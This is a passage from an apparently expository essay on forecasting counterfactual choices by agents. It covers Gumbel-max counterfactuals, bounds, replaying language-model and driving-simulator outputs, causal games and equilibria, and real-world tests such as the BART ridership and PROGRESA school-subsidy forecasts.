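The average is about 0.56, which no single graph predicts, so a forecaster should report the whole distribution. CAFE is a neural network that estimates such distributions directly. The researchers trained it on simulated data sets with known counterfactual outcomes. In the six-graph example, the error in its average forecast fell from 0.46 with 50 observations to 0.09 with 1,000. More data made its estimates of the three probabilities and outcomes more accurate, but couldn't show which graph was right.

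CAFE was also tested on seven simulated data sets whose graphs could in principle be worked out from unlimited data, and it had the lowest error of eight methods on six of them. Its forecasts were still poor on two of the data sets, with typical errors of 0.93 and 1.20, compared with 1.36 and 1.37 for assuming that the outcome wouldn't change. In a simulated factory that broke some of CAFE's assumptions, it predicted whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. It was right for 98% of parts at one force and all of them at another, compared with 93% and 12% for assuming no change.

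These tests concern valves and grapes, not agents' choices. The method also accounts for only part of the uncertainty. Its equal weights come from an assumption about which graphs are likely. Additive noise allows each graph only one answer, so the method gives no weight to the possibility that the commuter would have taken 22 trips.

### The Gumbel-max model

Additive noise doesn't suit a choice between a bus, a tram and a car, because the options aren't amounts. Oberst and Sontag propose the Gumbel-max model for such cases. If pⱼ(x) is the probability that the agent picks option j under conditions x, then

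choice = the option j with the largest value of log pⱼ(x) + gⱼ

where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), and each uⱼ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. This formula picks every option with exactly the right probability. It comes from the economics of discrete choice, where gⱼ is the random part of an option's payoff. To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst draws noise values that are consistent with the observed choice, puts in the new probabilities and finds the new largest value.

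The model has a property called counterfactual stability: if the agent picked i, a change in conditions can switch its choice to j only if j's probability is multiplied by a larger factor than i's. This is because the agent picked i when log pᵢ + gᵢ was at least as large as log pⱼ + gⱼ, and changing the conditions adds log(pᵢ′/pᵢ) to the first score and log(pⱼ′/pⱼ) to the second, where the primes mark the new probabilities. For example, an agent that picked A when the probabilities of A and B were 0.6 and 0.4 would certainly have picked A at 0.7 and 0.3.

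Other ways of generating the same choices lack this property. A program could lay the options' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four options:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the change | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the program picked option 2, so the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. The same point now gives option 3 if the options lie on the line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and option 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Option 3 seems an odd answer, because it became less likely and option 2 did not. Stability rules out that answer, but no data could, because both orders produce the same probabilities.

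The analyst therefore has to decide whether to require stability. Haugh and Singal argue that this requirement needs to be justified by knowledge of the subject, and that it can fail to exclude outcomes it seems designed to rule out. In their example, outcomes are bad, better or best with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. An untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still permits a bad outcome for this patient under treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" and leaves that of "bad" unchanged. Under the Gumbel-max formula, the chance of this bad outcome is about 6%. Haugh and Singal also show that other models have the stability property, so an analyst can require stability without using Gumbel-max.

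### Bounds without such assumptions

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a model can report every answer that fits the data. Let a be the probability of the observed choice under the actual conditions, and b the probability of some choice under the alternative conditions. The chance that this agent would have made the second choice lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) / a and min(a, b) / a

For the agent with the coin, a and b are both 1/2, so the range is 0 to 1. For the commuter who refused at a fare of 2, it is 1/2 to 1. The range is much narrower for consistent agents. If an agent picks action 1 on 90% of occasions under red and 95% under green, and it picked action 1 under red on a past occasion, the probability that it would have picked action 1 under green is at least 0.94.

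Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculated such ranges for how simulated environments would have responded to different actions. The average width was 0.10 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.65 in a more random one. They then required stability, and also required that an outcome that could have happened but didn't not become more likely in the counterfactual. Together, these requirements narrowed the average widths only to 0.08 and 0.55. In a small example, the probability of one outcome could be anything from 0 to 1 without assumptions, but was 0.65 under Gumbel-max and exactly 0.6 under the two requirements together.

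Lally and colleagues then chose the actions with the best worst-case score within the ranges. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the average worst-case score was 1,660 for these actions and −85 for actions chosen with Gumbel-max. When they instead predicted the average score of a new policy in the more random grid world, Gumbel-max's prediction was close to the true average. Oberst and Sontag's result implies that such a prediction can be accurate whether or not the individual counterfactuals are right.

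For more complicated causal graphs, *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) shows how to find the tightest possible bounds by optimisation, provided the observed variables have finitely many values. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) finds that adding monotonicity or stability often makes bounds much tighter. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities a and b.

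An uncertain counterfactual can still help find mistakes. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, and standard methods wrongly rated it better than the doctors' policy. They used the Gumbel-max model to identify the 10% of patients who had died but supposedly would have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, because the learned model had no information about blood sugar.

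### Replaying an agent in a simulator

If the agent is a program and someone has recorded its random numbers, an analyst can recover the result of the hidden coin. Déletang and colleagues, whose maze agents appeared earlier, write the agent and its environment as deterministic functions of a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. An analyst can rewind a run, change one thing and let the run continue with the same seed. For the agent with the coin, one replay with a green light would show which rule the program follows.

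The replay must give each decision the same random number as before. If the change makes the program draw one extra number early on, every later decision gets a different number, and the result reflects both the change and the new random numbers.

Déletang and colleagues also consider what to do when replay is impossible, for example because the agent is a company's private system. In their example, one of two gates opens at random, each leading to an identical room with a red pill and a green pill. An unknown agent enters the left room and takes the red pill. They ask whether it would also have taken the red pill if the other gate had opened.

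In one experiment, researchers trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and assumed that an unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. After seeing it take a red pill, they put the probability that it was the red type at 0.996. The probability that it would also have taken the red pill in the other room was 0.992, or about 0.996 × 0.996, because even a red-type agent occasionally takes the wrong pill.

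That answer depends on the choice of reference agents. Suppose a third type, which takes red pills in the left room and green ones in the right, was as likely as the other two. The same observation would then fit two types equally well, and the answer would drop to about 1/2. Déletang and colleagues accept that nobody can check such a counterfactual, and that it is meaningless without a suitable reference population.

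### Replaying a language model's words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a neural network gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that uses the Gumbel-max formula and stores the state of the random number generator at every step. This lets them change a word in the text and regenerate the rest using the same random numbers.

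In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island but loses everything she loves. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random noise, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original noise, it matched the original for another sentence or so, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. The noise was the same, so the different ending must be due to the change of name.

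Chatzi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,000 prompts and two small models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, changing one random token at a time. The regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the noise. The similarity confirms that the method works as designed, but it isn't evidence that the counterfactuals are correct, because stability favours the original tokens by construction.

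They also used Llama to generate fictional census records for 114 people and then changed each person's sex. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. This pattern was not visible in the original records, where men and women had the same median income.

A replay shows what one network and one sampler would have produced with particular random numbers. A different sampler could give each token the same probability as the first sampler did and still continue the story differently. In the census test, the number of people whose income changes therefore depends partly on the sampler, although the average change does not. The replay also doesn't show why the network's probabilities changed, or whether real incomes would respond in the same way.

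*Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends the method to student writing. The method can recover noise values that fit an existing text, change the model's input and generate an alternative version. But a student doesn't choose words by adding Gumbel noise to a language model's scores. The recovered noise describes how the student's text differs from the model's predictions, and we can only assume that it would carry over to what the student would have written otherwise.

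### Replaying a drive

Driving world models are networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see if the car followed a given path. Developers of several such models have described this as counterfactual prediction. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that the models usually receive only the video from before the change of path. If another car pulled out of a side street after that point, nothing in the model's input would indicate that the alternative video should include it. The model therefore skips the first of the three steps for computing a counterfactual, which is updating on what happened.

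The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same scene more than once. They created 186 cases and recorded each one three times:

- the original drive, in which something happens, such as a car pulling out;
- the same scene and event, but with the camera car accelerating, braking or stopping;
- the same change of speed, but without the event.

The models had to predict a one-second segment of the second recording. A score of 1 means the prediction matches that recording, and 0 means it matches the third, where nothing happened.

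| Model | Without the rest of the original drive | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.67 |

To use the rest of the original drive, the researchers estimated the distance to everything in each frame, redrew the scene from the camera's new position, and let the world model fill the gaps. Redrawing alone scored 0.68 and 0.67, so nearly all the improvement in the scores came from the recorded evidence, while the world models mainly improved the picture.

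The score doesn't fully test whether a prediction is about the right drive. In a simpler version of the method, redrawn frames from a different drive with a similar event scored 0.62 and 0.64, almost as high as frames from the correct drive. A second measure, which compares image details, did separate them. For Vista, the distance from the true counterfactual was 0.23 with the correct drive and 0.56 with the wrong one.

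The other vehicles in these tests followed fixed scripts, so the researchers knew they would behave the same way whatever the camera car did. This assumption is reasonable for about a second, before other drivers can react. Over longer periods, Zhang and colleagues warn, the method would copy behaviour that the change should have altered. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down would keep walking in the generated video.

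## What changes when several agents respond to one another?

The pedestrian who would have stopped for a slower car was responding to the driver's choices. When agents respond to one another, a change aimed at one of them can also change the rules the others use to choose.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes a car in which an obstacle detector, a driving assistant and a human driver each follow a fixed equation. When there is an obstacle and the human is distracted, the detector signals the assistant, which brakes. If someone switches the detector off, the model predicts a crash. That prediction is right if the driver doesn't know about the detector. But a driver who knows it is off may watch the road more closely, in which case the driver's old equation no longer holds.

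When each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, we can't work out each agent's policy separately. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. A game can have several Nash equilibria.

### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* extends influence diagrams like Mr Jones's to several agents. In a causal game, each agent has its own decision and utility variables, and modellers usually assume that each agent's policy is a best response to the others. The agents' policies can depend on each other, even though the events in the game form no loops.

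A question about the game has one answer for each equilibrium, so an analyst can ask whether something is true in every equilibrium or in at least one.

In the paper's main example, half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring program has information only on whether the worker has a degree. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

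We start with the firm. If an applicant is hard-working with probability h, hiring brings the firm 3h − 2(1 − h) on average and rejecting brings −h. Hiring is better when h is above 1/3. The game then has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
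| Half of the hard workers | All graduates and 4/5 of the others | 4 |
| Everyone | All graduates, and at most 3/5 of any others | 3.5 |

In the second row, a third of the people without degrees are hard-working, so the firm doesn't mind whether it hires them. A hard worker gets the same payoff of 4 with a degree (5 − 1) or without one (4/5 × 5).

Now we can ask three questions that sound alike:

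- **How well off is a worker whom we see go to university?** The observation rules out the first row. In the second row this worker must be hard-working and gets 4, and in the third the average is 3.5, so the answer is 3.5 or 4.
- **What if someone sends a random worker to university without telling the firm?** The firm's policy stays the same. In the last two rows the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average. In the first, the answer could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, because the equilibrium doesn't settle how the firm treats a graduate it never expected to meet. (The paper gives only the two ends of this range.)
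- **What if a lottery sends half of all workers, and the firm knows?** A degree is now no evidence of hard work, so the firm hires everyone. The worker's average utility is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

The lottery directly changes only how workers end up at university, but this also changes whom the firm hires. The original game had several equilibria, but the lottery leaves a single answer.

The paper also applies causal games to British home insurance, where firms charged new customers less than existing ones and the regulator proposed to ban the practice. In the model, a policy costs a firm £206 to provide and is worth £296 to a customer. One firm has 60% of the customers and its rival has 40%. Switching firms costs £38 for 72% of customers, and the rest never switch. Without the ban, firms charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. With the ban, the larger firm charges £288 and the smaller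 one £250 in the published solution, which leaves the average customer about £29 worse off, although the regulator had expected customers to gain.

However, those prices are not an equilibrium of the model as the paper describes it. The larger firm's mobile customers are indifferent between paying £288 to stay and paying £250 plus £38 to switch. If they stay, the smaller firm would gain by charging £249 and attracting them all. If they leave, the larger firm would gain by charging £287 to keep them. If some stay and some leave, at least one firm would still gain from a price cut. The £29 loss therefore doesn't follow from the model's assumptions.

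### Two firms and two standards

Two firms each choose between technical standards A and B. Each firm gains 2 if both adopt A, 1 if both adopt B, and nothing if they differ. Both use B. A subsidy then raises each firm's gain from both adopting A to 3. Will they switch?

A firm that switches alone gives up 1 and gets nothing, so staying with B is still an equilibrium. Both using A is an equilibrium too. There is also a third, in which each firm chooses at random. A firm is willing to do this only if the other picks A with a probability q that makes the two standards equally good:

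3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4

Before the subsidy, the condition was 2q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/3, so the subsidy makes each firm less likely to use A in this equilibrium. The model forecasts three possible outcomes: both firms use A, both use B, or each uses A a quarter of the time.

To forecast whether the firms will switch, we also need a rule for selecting an equilibrium. One common rule is that agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them. It predicts A, but it also predicted A before the subsidy, when the firms were using B, which is evidence against it. If we assume instead that firms keep doing what they did as long as it remains an equilibrium, the forecast is B. We could also base the forecast on what each firm expects of the other. Switching now pays if a firm thinks the other will switch with a probability above 1/4, compared with 1/3 before the subsidy. This makes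 a switch easier, but we would need evidence about the firms' expectations to say whether it will happen.

Defining counterfactuals in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* involves a similar choice. After a change, an analyst can work out every policy afresh or keep as much of the observed behaviour as the change allows. The paper mostly works out policies afresh because this is simpler. For the two firms, that would mean ignoring their observed use of B, the only evidence about which equilibrium they tend to reach.

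Some changes make a selection rule unnecessary. If the government pays a firm 1.5 for using A whatever the other firm does, then using A alone earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 from matching on B. A is now the better choice regardless of what the other firm does, so we can predict that both firms will switch to A. Boston's strategy-proof school assignment relies on the same principle, since a family's best ranking of schools doesn't depend on how other families rank them.

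### Changes that only some agents see

The distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions is too coarse when one agent knows about a change and another doesn't. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let each agent know about a different set of changes. They prove that any change to a causal game can be built from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They also prove that an analyst can arrange these operations in an order that passes through the game as each agent sees it. The calculation then goes in stages:

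1. Find the equilibria of the game as the first group of agents sees it, and fix those agents' policies.
2. Apply the next changes, undoing earlier ones if necessary, and do the same for the agents who see that version.
3. Once every policy is fixed, apply any remaining changes and compute what happens.

Suppose one of the two firms commits to standard A. If the other firm knows this before it chooses, its best response is A, and both gain. Otherwise, it may stay with B, and both get nothing.

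Mishra and colleagues show that a partly visible reward can even backfire. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to stay silent or betray the other. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other gets five years. The only equilibrium is for both to betray, which gives them a total of four years.

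Now someone offers to free both if both stay silent, but tells only Alice. In the game she sees, mutual silence is also an equilibrium, because she can't do better than going free. If she picks between the two equilibria by tossing a coin, and Bob betrays her as before, their total sentence is five years half the time and four years otherwise. The expected total rises to 4.5 years, even though the offer itself could only shorten their sentences.

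That result depends on Alice wrongly thinking that Bob has also heard the offer. If she knows he hasn't, she expects him to betray her and betrays him too, so the total stays at four years. A forecaster therefore needs to know what each agent has heard and what it thinks the others have heard.

### Impulses that carry information

Agents may have an impulse to act in some way, rather than a calculated policy, and the hidden causes of that impulse may also affect how well the action turns out. In *Counterfactual Rationality*, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim study games between such agents.

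In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each suspect's circumstances, such as the quality of the defence lawyer, are favourable with probability 0.4. The suspects can't observe their circumstances, but these affect their impulses. On average over circumstances, each gets −1 if both cooperate by staying silent and −1.9 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets −0.5 and the other −7. Suspects who ignore their impulses therefore both defect and get −1.9.

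Some suspects read their circumstances correctly and have an impulse to cooperate exactly when those circumstances are favourable. Others always misread them and have the opposite impulse. An experimenter who assigned actions to suspects would measure the same average payoffs for both kinds. But when both suspects follow their impulses, each gets 0 if they read their circumstances correctly and −2.4 if they misread them.

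A counterfactual strategy is a rule for turning an impulse into an action. The agent notices what it is about to do and considers what it would get by doing something else, given that it had this impulse. With two actions there are four such strategies. The table gives the first suspect's payoff when both suspects misread their circumstances:

| First suspect's strategy | Other follows impulse | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other does the opposite |
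|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow impulse | −2.4 | −1.2 | −8.9 | −7.7 |
| Always cooperate | −2.6 | −1.0 | −7.0 | −5.3 |
| Always defect | 0 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| Do the opposite | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because a suspect who does the opposite of their impulse gets 0 instead of −1.9. If both do the opposite, both get 0, and neither can gain by changing strategy.

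Having more options can leave a player worse off. In another of the paper's games, one player gets 0 at equilibrium when it can't use counterfactual strategies and −1 when it can, because the opponent then responds differently. Maiti and colleagues therefore define a Causal Nash Equilibrium in two steps. Each agent first chooses which kinds of strategy to allow itself: following impulses, ignoring them, either of the two, or any counterfactual strategy. The agents then play an equilibrium of the resulting game, and the payoffs at that equilibrium are the payoffs for the first choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both agents choose counterfactual strategies and get 0. In the other game, the player gives them up and gets 0 instead of −1. This works only if the opponent believes that the player has given up the extra options, since the player would do better by using them once the opponent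 had settled on a strategy.

*Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the theory to games with several moves and tests it in simulation. In Kuhn poker, two players each receive one card from a deck of three and bet on who has the higher one. The researchers added body language that gave a player the right intuition about the opponent's card 80% of the time. A player who used this intuition made money over repeated hands against an opponent who played the standard equilibrium strategy, which ignores the intuition.

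They also tested tit-for-tat, a well-known repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategy that copies the opponent's last move. Against an opponent who read circumstances correctly and followed the resulting impulses, tit-for-tat got −3.56 per round and the opponent got −0.08. The opponent defected in 60% of rounds, whenever circumstances were unfavourable, so tit-for-tat also defected 60% of the time, but one round late and regardless of the new circumstances. Always defecting did better than tit-for-tat, with −2.4 per round.

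Maiti and Bareinboim, in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, had an agent learn such a strategy from 100,000 random trials without ever seeing the opponent's impulses. Over 10,000 rounds, its total payoff stayed near zero, while tit-for-tat ended near −35,000 and always defecting near −23,000. In this paper, a Causal Nash Equilibrium is one in which no agent gains by switching to another counterfactual strategy, without the earlier step of choosing which kinds to allow. In a separate simulation, wind moved the agents' targets, blocked their sensors and pushed the agents. Agents that could use the push as a clue to the wind scored higher, and in one task their advantage grew from about 3 points without wind to 29 with three or more gusts.

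All of these simulations gave agents impulses that contained useful information, so they can't show how often people's impulses are informative. A player using an equilibrium strategy for ordinary poker is also bound to be at a disadvantage against someone who can partly see their cards. Game theorists could treat an impulse as a private signal, and the learning method in *Learning in Causal Markov Games* does so when it solves for an equilibrium. The causal account adds an explanation of why experiments that only assign actions can't measure the value of that signal. To measure it, an experimenter has to record what an agent was about to do before assigning an action at random.

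Knowing the payoffs of actions may not be enough to predict what agents will do. For example, suspects who ignore their impulses always defect, while those who follow them defect 60% of the time if they read their circumstances correctly and 40% if they misread them.

### Forecasts without a selection rule

Econometricians can forecast behaviour in real markets without assuming which equilibrium the firms will select. Suppose two airlines, X and Y, are deciding which routes to fly, and 30% of the routes are profitable only for X, 20% only for Y, and 50% for either airline alone but not for both together. If we leave aside equilibria in which airlines choose at random, X could fly anywhere from 30% to 80% of the routes. But exactly one airline flies each route in all of these equilibria, so we can still forecast that 100% of the routes will have a service.

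Federico Ciliberto and Elie Tamer used this idea in a 2009 study of American airlines. If each market is in some equilibrium, then for any outcome, such as "only X flies",

share of markets where it is the only equilibrium ≤ share where it occurs ≤ share where it is an equilibrium

"Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets" kept all the payoffs consistent with such inequalities, instead of adding a selection rule to obtain one estimate. It then forecast that repealing a law restricting flights from Dallas Love Field would increase the number of markets served from that airport.

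Analysts often don't know what the firms knew, either. Suppose half of all markets are good and half are bad, and a firm earns 1 by entering a good one and loses 1 by entering a bad one. The firm enters half the time, either because it can tell which markets are good or because it can't and tosses a coin. If a subsidy adds 0.5 to the payoff from entering, an informed firm still avoids the bad markets, where it would lose 0.5. An uninformed firm now expects to gain 0.5 and always enters. The analyst can forecast only that the firm will enter between half and all of the markets. If the analyst also sees that every market the firm entered was good, the firm must have known which ones were good, and the analyst can forecast that it will still enter half.

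Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris developed a general version of this for games in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (2022). They consider everything the players might have known that is consistent with how they behaved, and assume that the players know the same things under the new rules. If the game has finitely many players, actions and states of the world, the possible forecasts are the solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities, so a computer can find the highest and lowest. The range may be wide, and it can be wrong if the new rules give players a reason to find out more.

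### First encounters with a new game

These methods still assume agents are in some equilibrium. That is plausible for airlines that have competed for years, but people who play a game for the first time have no experience of how others play it. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, participants chose numbers from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. The average first choice was about 37, but choices moved towards 0 when the same group played again.

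Level-k models explain such results by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and chooses 33, and a level-2 player responds to level 1 with 22. In the example of the two firms with the subsidy, a level-1 firm expects the other to choose at random, which would give it an average of 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B. It therefore picks A, and so does every higher-level firm. But the firms have used B in the past, and if a level-0 firm keeps using B, every higher-level firm uses B too. The forecast depends on an assumption about level 0 instead of a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

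Another alternative, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, is quantal response equilibrium. Agents respond to one another but make mistakes, and they make costly mistakes less often. The logit version uses the same formula as the bus company's engine replacements, with an added factor λ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · advantage of A))

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. If the other firm uses A with probability p, the advantage of A is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 before the subsidy and 4p − 1 after it. An equilibrium is a value of p for which the formula gives p again. The table follows firms that start out mostly using B:

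| λ | Use of A before the subsidy | Use of A after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | under 1% | under 1% |

When λ is 3.5, the firms choose A by mistake often enough that the subsidy leads them to try it more. As each firm uses A more, A becomes more attractive to the other, until both have switched. When λ is 5, mistakes are too rare to start this process. An analyst who assumes that λ stays the same can therefore use the firms' past mistakes to forecast whether they will switch. The model predicts that they will switch if they used A on 5% of past occasions, and that they will stay with B if they almost never used it.

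## How well have such predictions worked for people?

Economists have occasionally tested such models by predicting how real people would respond to a new railway, subsidy or set of rules, then looking at what they did. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, say that supporters and critics of these models agree there are too few such tests.

### What makes a fair test?

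A forecaster shouldn't be able to adjust the model to fit the outcome. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, survey studies that combine economic models with randomised trials. They say that, in their experience, researchers often choose a model by repeatedly checking its fit and changing it. After many rounds, a good fit to the same data is weak evidence that the model will work elsewhere.

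A held-out test avoids this problem. With a randomised trial, researchers can fit the model to the people who didn't get the treatment and forecast the behaviour of those who did, or the reverse. Publishing a forecast before the event is a stricter test. Pathak and Shi point out that a researcher who already has the held-out data can try several models and report the one that matches it. Even hearing roughly how a policy turned out might influence the choice of model.

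A good test should also involve a change outside past experience. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes a weak test and a stronger one. In the weak test, a model fitted to young men's jobs up to the age of 26 forecast their jobs at later ages. People's jobs change fairly regularly with age, so several different models could have done well. In the stronger test, researchers used data from before 1982 to forecast how many workers at one firm would leave when it offered those over 55 a bonus to retire. A model that assumed workers plan ahead did better than a purely statistical one.

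Finally, a fair test compares a model's forecast with a simple alternative. If ridership in the bus town goes from 50% to 51% after some change, a forecast of 52% is no more accurate than a forecast of no change. In the study of young men's jobs, the economic model forecast white-collar work better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar work worse.

### The random-utility model

Most of these tests use a random-utility model, in which each option j has a utility for person i with two parts:

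uᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The first part depends on things the analyst has recorded, such as cost and travel time. The second is the random part, which the person knows but the analyst doesn't. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, the logit formula from the engine-replacement example extends to any number of options:

P(j) = e^(vⱼ) / (e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + … + e^(vₙ))

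Suppose that data on drivers and bus passengers show that v falls by 0.5 for each unit of cost and by 0.05 for each minute of travel. The analyst can then calculate v for a train that nobody has taken yet:

| | Cost | Minutes | v | Share without train | Share with train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 20 | −3.0 | 73% | 51% |
| Bus | 2 | 60 | −4.0 | 27% | 19% |
| Train | 3 | 40 | −3.5 | | 31% |

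The model can forecast demand for the train because it represents the train as a new combination of familiar features. It also implies that the car and the bus each lose the same fraction of their passengers to the train, about 31%. That is doubtful if the train is much more like the bus than like the car. A mixed logit model relaxes this restriction by letting the weights on cost and time vary from person to person.

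A random-utility model is in effect a structural causal model. Its equation sets the choice to the option with the highest utility, the recorded features are direct causes of the choice, and the random parts of utility are background factors. To forecast the effect of a new fare or train, the analyst changes the features or the list of options and keeps the rest of the equation. The forecast relies on the usual assumptions that there is no hidden confounder and that the choice mechanism stays the same.

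However, the model usually has no equations for the costs and times themselves. If the train takes enough cars off the road to make driving faster, the analyst has to add that effect separately.

### San Francisco's new railway

McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls looking for an "acid test" of this method in the early 1970s. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction around San Francisco, and McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use it. The team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

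Transport planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones. In these models, travel between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. Such a model can't easily represent a new kind of transport or a person's reasons for choosing it. The official forecast, loosely based on gravity calculations, was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while McFadden's team forecast 6.3%.

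| Journey to work | Forecast | Actual | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |

The forecast for BART was much better than the official one, but its near-perfect accuracy was partly luck. McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so it underestimated the importance of reaching stations by car or bus. It also overestimated bus use.

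The table shows that two errors in the model's forecast offset each other. The model forecast that 21.2% of commuters would use public transport, but only 18.4% did. It also forecast that 30% of those passengers would choose BART, but 34% did. Correcting only the first error would have given a BART forecast of about 5.5%, and correcting only the second would have given about 7.1%. Both figures are still far closer to the actual share than the official forecast of 15%, so the method's advantage over that forecast doesn't depend on the errors cancelling.

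### Mexico's school subsidy

The PROGRESA programme, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school, let economists compare a model with a randomised experiment. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the programme or serve as controls. Benefits were about a quarter of an average family's income.

Todd and Wolpin wanted to forecast the effect without using any data from families who had received the subsidy. State schools charged no fees, so there were no past price changes to learn from. They used differences in what children could earn by working instead. A simplified version of their model shows why this works. Let w be the wage a child could earn, and let a + ε be the value the parents place on schooling, in money. The parents send the child to school if

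a + ε > w

With a subsidy of b for attending, the condition becomes

a + ε + b > w, or a + ε > w − b

So a subsidy of b should have the same effect as a wage that is lower by b. This makes it possible to predict the effect of a new subsidy from the way parents already trade off school against money. Suppose 60% of children who could earn 10 attend school, compared with 70% of those who could earn 8. If their parents value schooling equally, a subsidy of 2 should raise attendance in the first group to 70%.

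In the full model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and which of their children will go to school, work or stay at home. Todd and Wolpin fitted it to families without land, using data from the control villages and pre-subsidy data from the other villages. They then forecast 1998 school attendance in the villages that received the subsidy.

The experimental effects in the next table are ranges because they can be calculated in three ways: by comparing the two sets of villages in 1998, by comparing the subsidised villages before and after the subsidy, or by combining both comparisons. The forecast effects are the attendance the model predicts with the subsidy minus actual attendance, for three groups that hadn't received it.

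| Group | Attendance with subsidy: actual | Forecast | Effect in experiment (points) | Forecast effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 71.4% | 72.3% | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 71.6% | 72.9% | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
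| Girls 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

The attendance forecasts for the first four groups were within 1.3 points of actual attendance. The forecast effects were reasonable for girls, though too low for girls who were behind in school. They were too high for boys in every group.

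The close match in attendance makes the model look better than it was. Among children aged 12 to 15 in the control villages in 1998, the model put attendance at 61.8% for girls and 68.8% for boys, but the true figures were 66.5% and 72.5%. These forecasts were about four points too low, and in the subsidised villages an overestimate of the subsidy's effect roughly cancelled that error. The model's forecasts for the subsidised villages with and without the subsidy differ by about 12 points for both sexes, while comparing the two sets of villages gives an effect of 7.9 points for girls and 3.8 for boys. The model's error was about half that of a forecast of no effect for girls, but about twice as large for boys.

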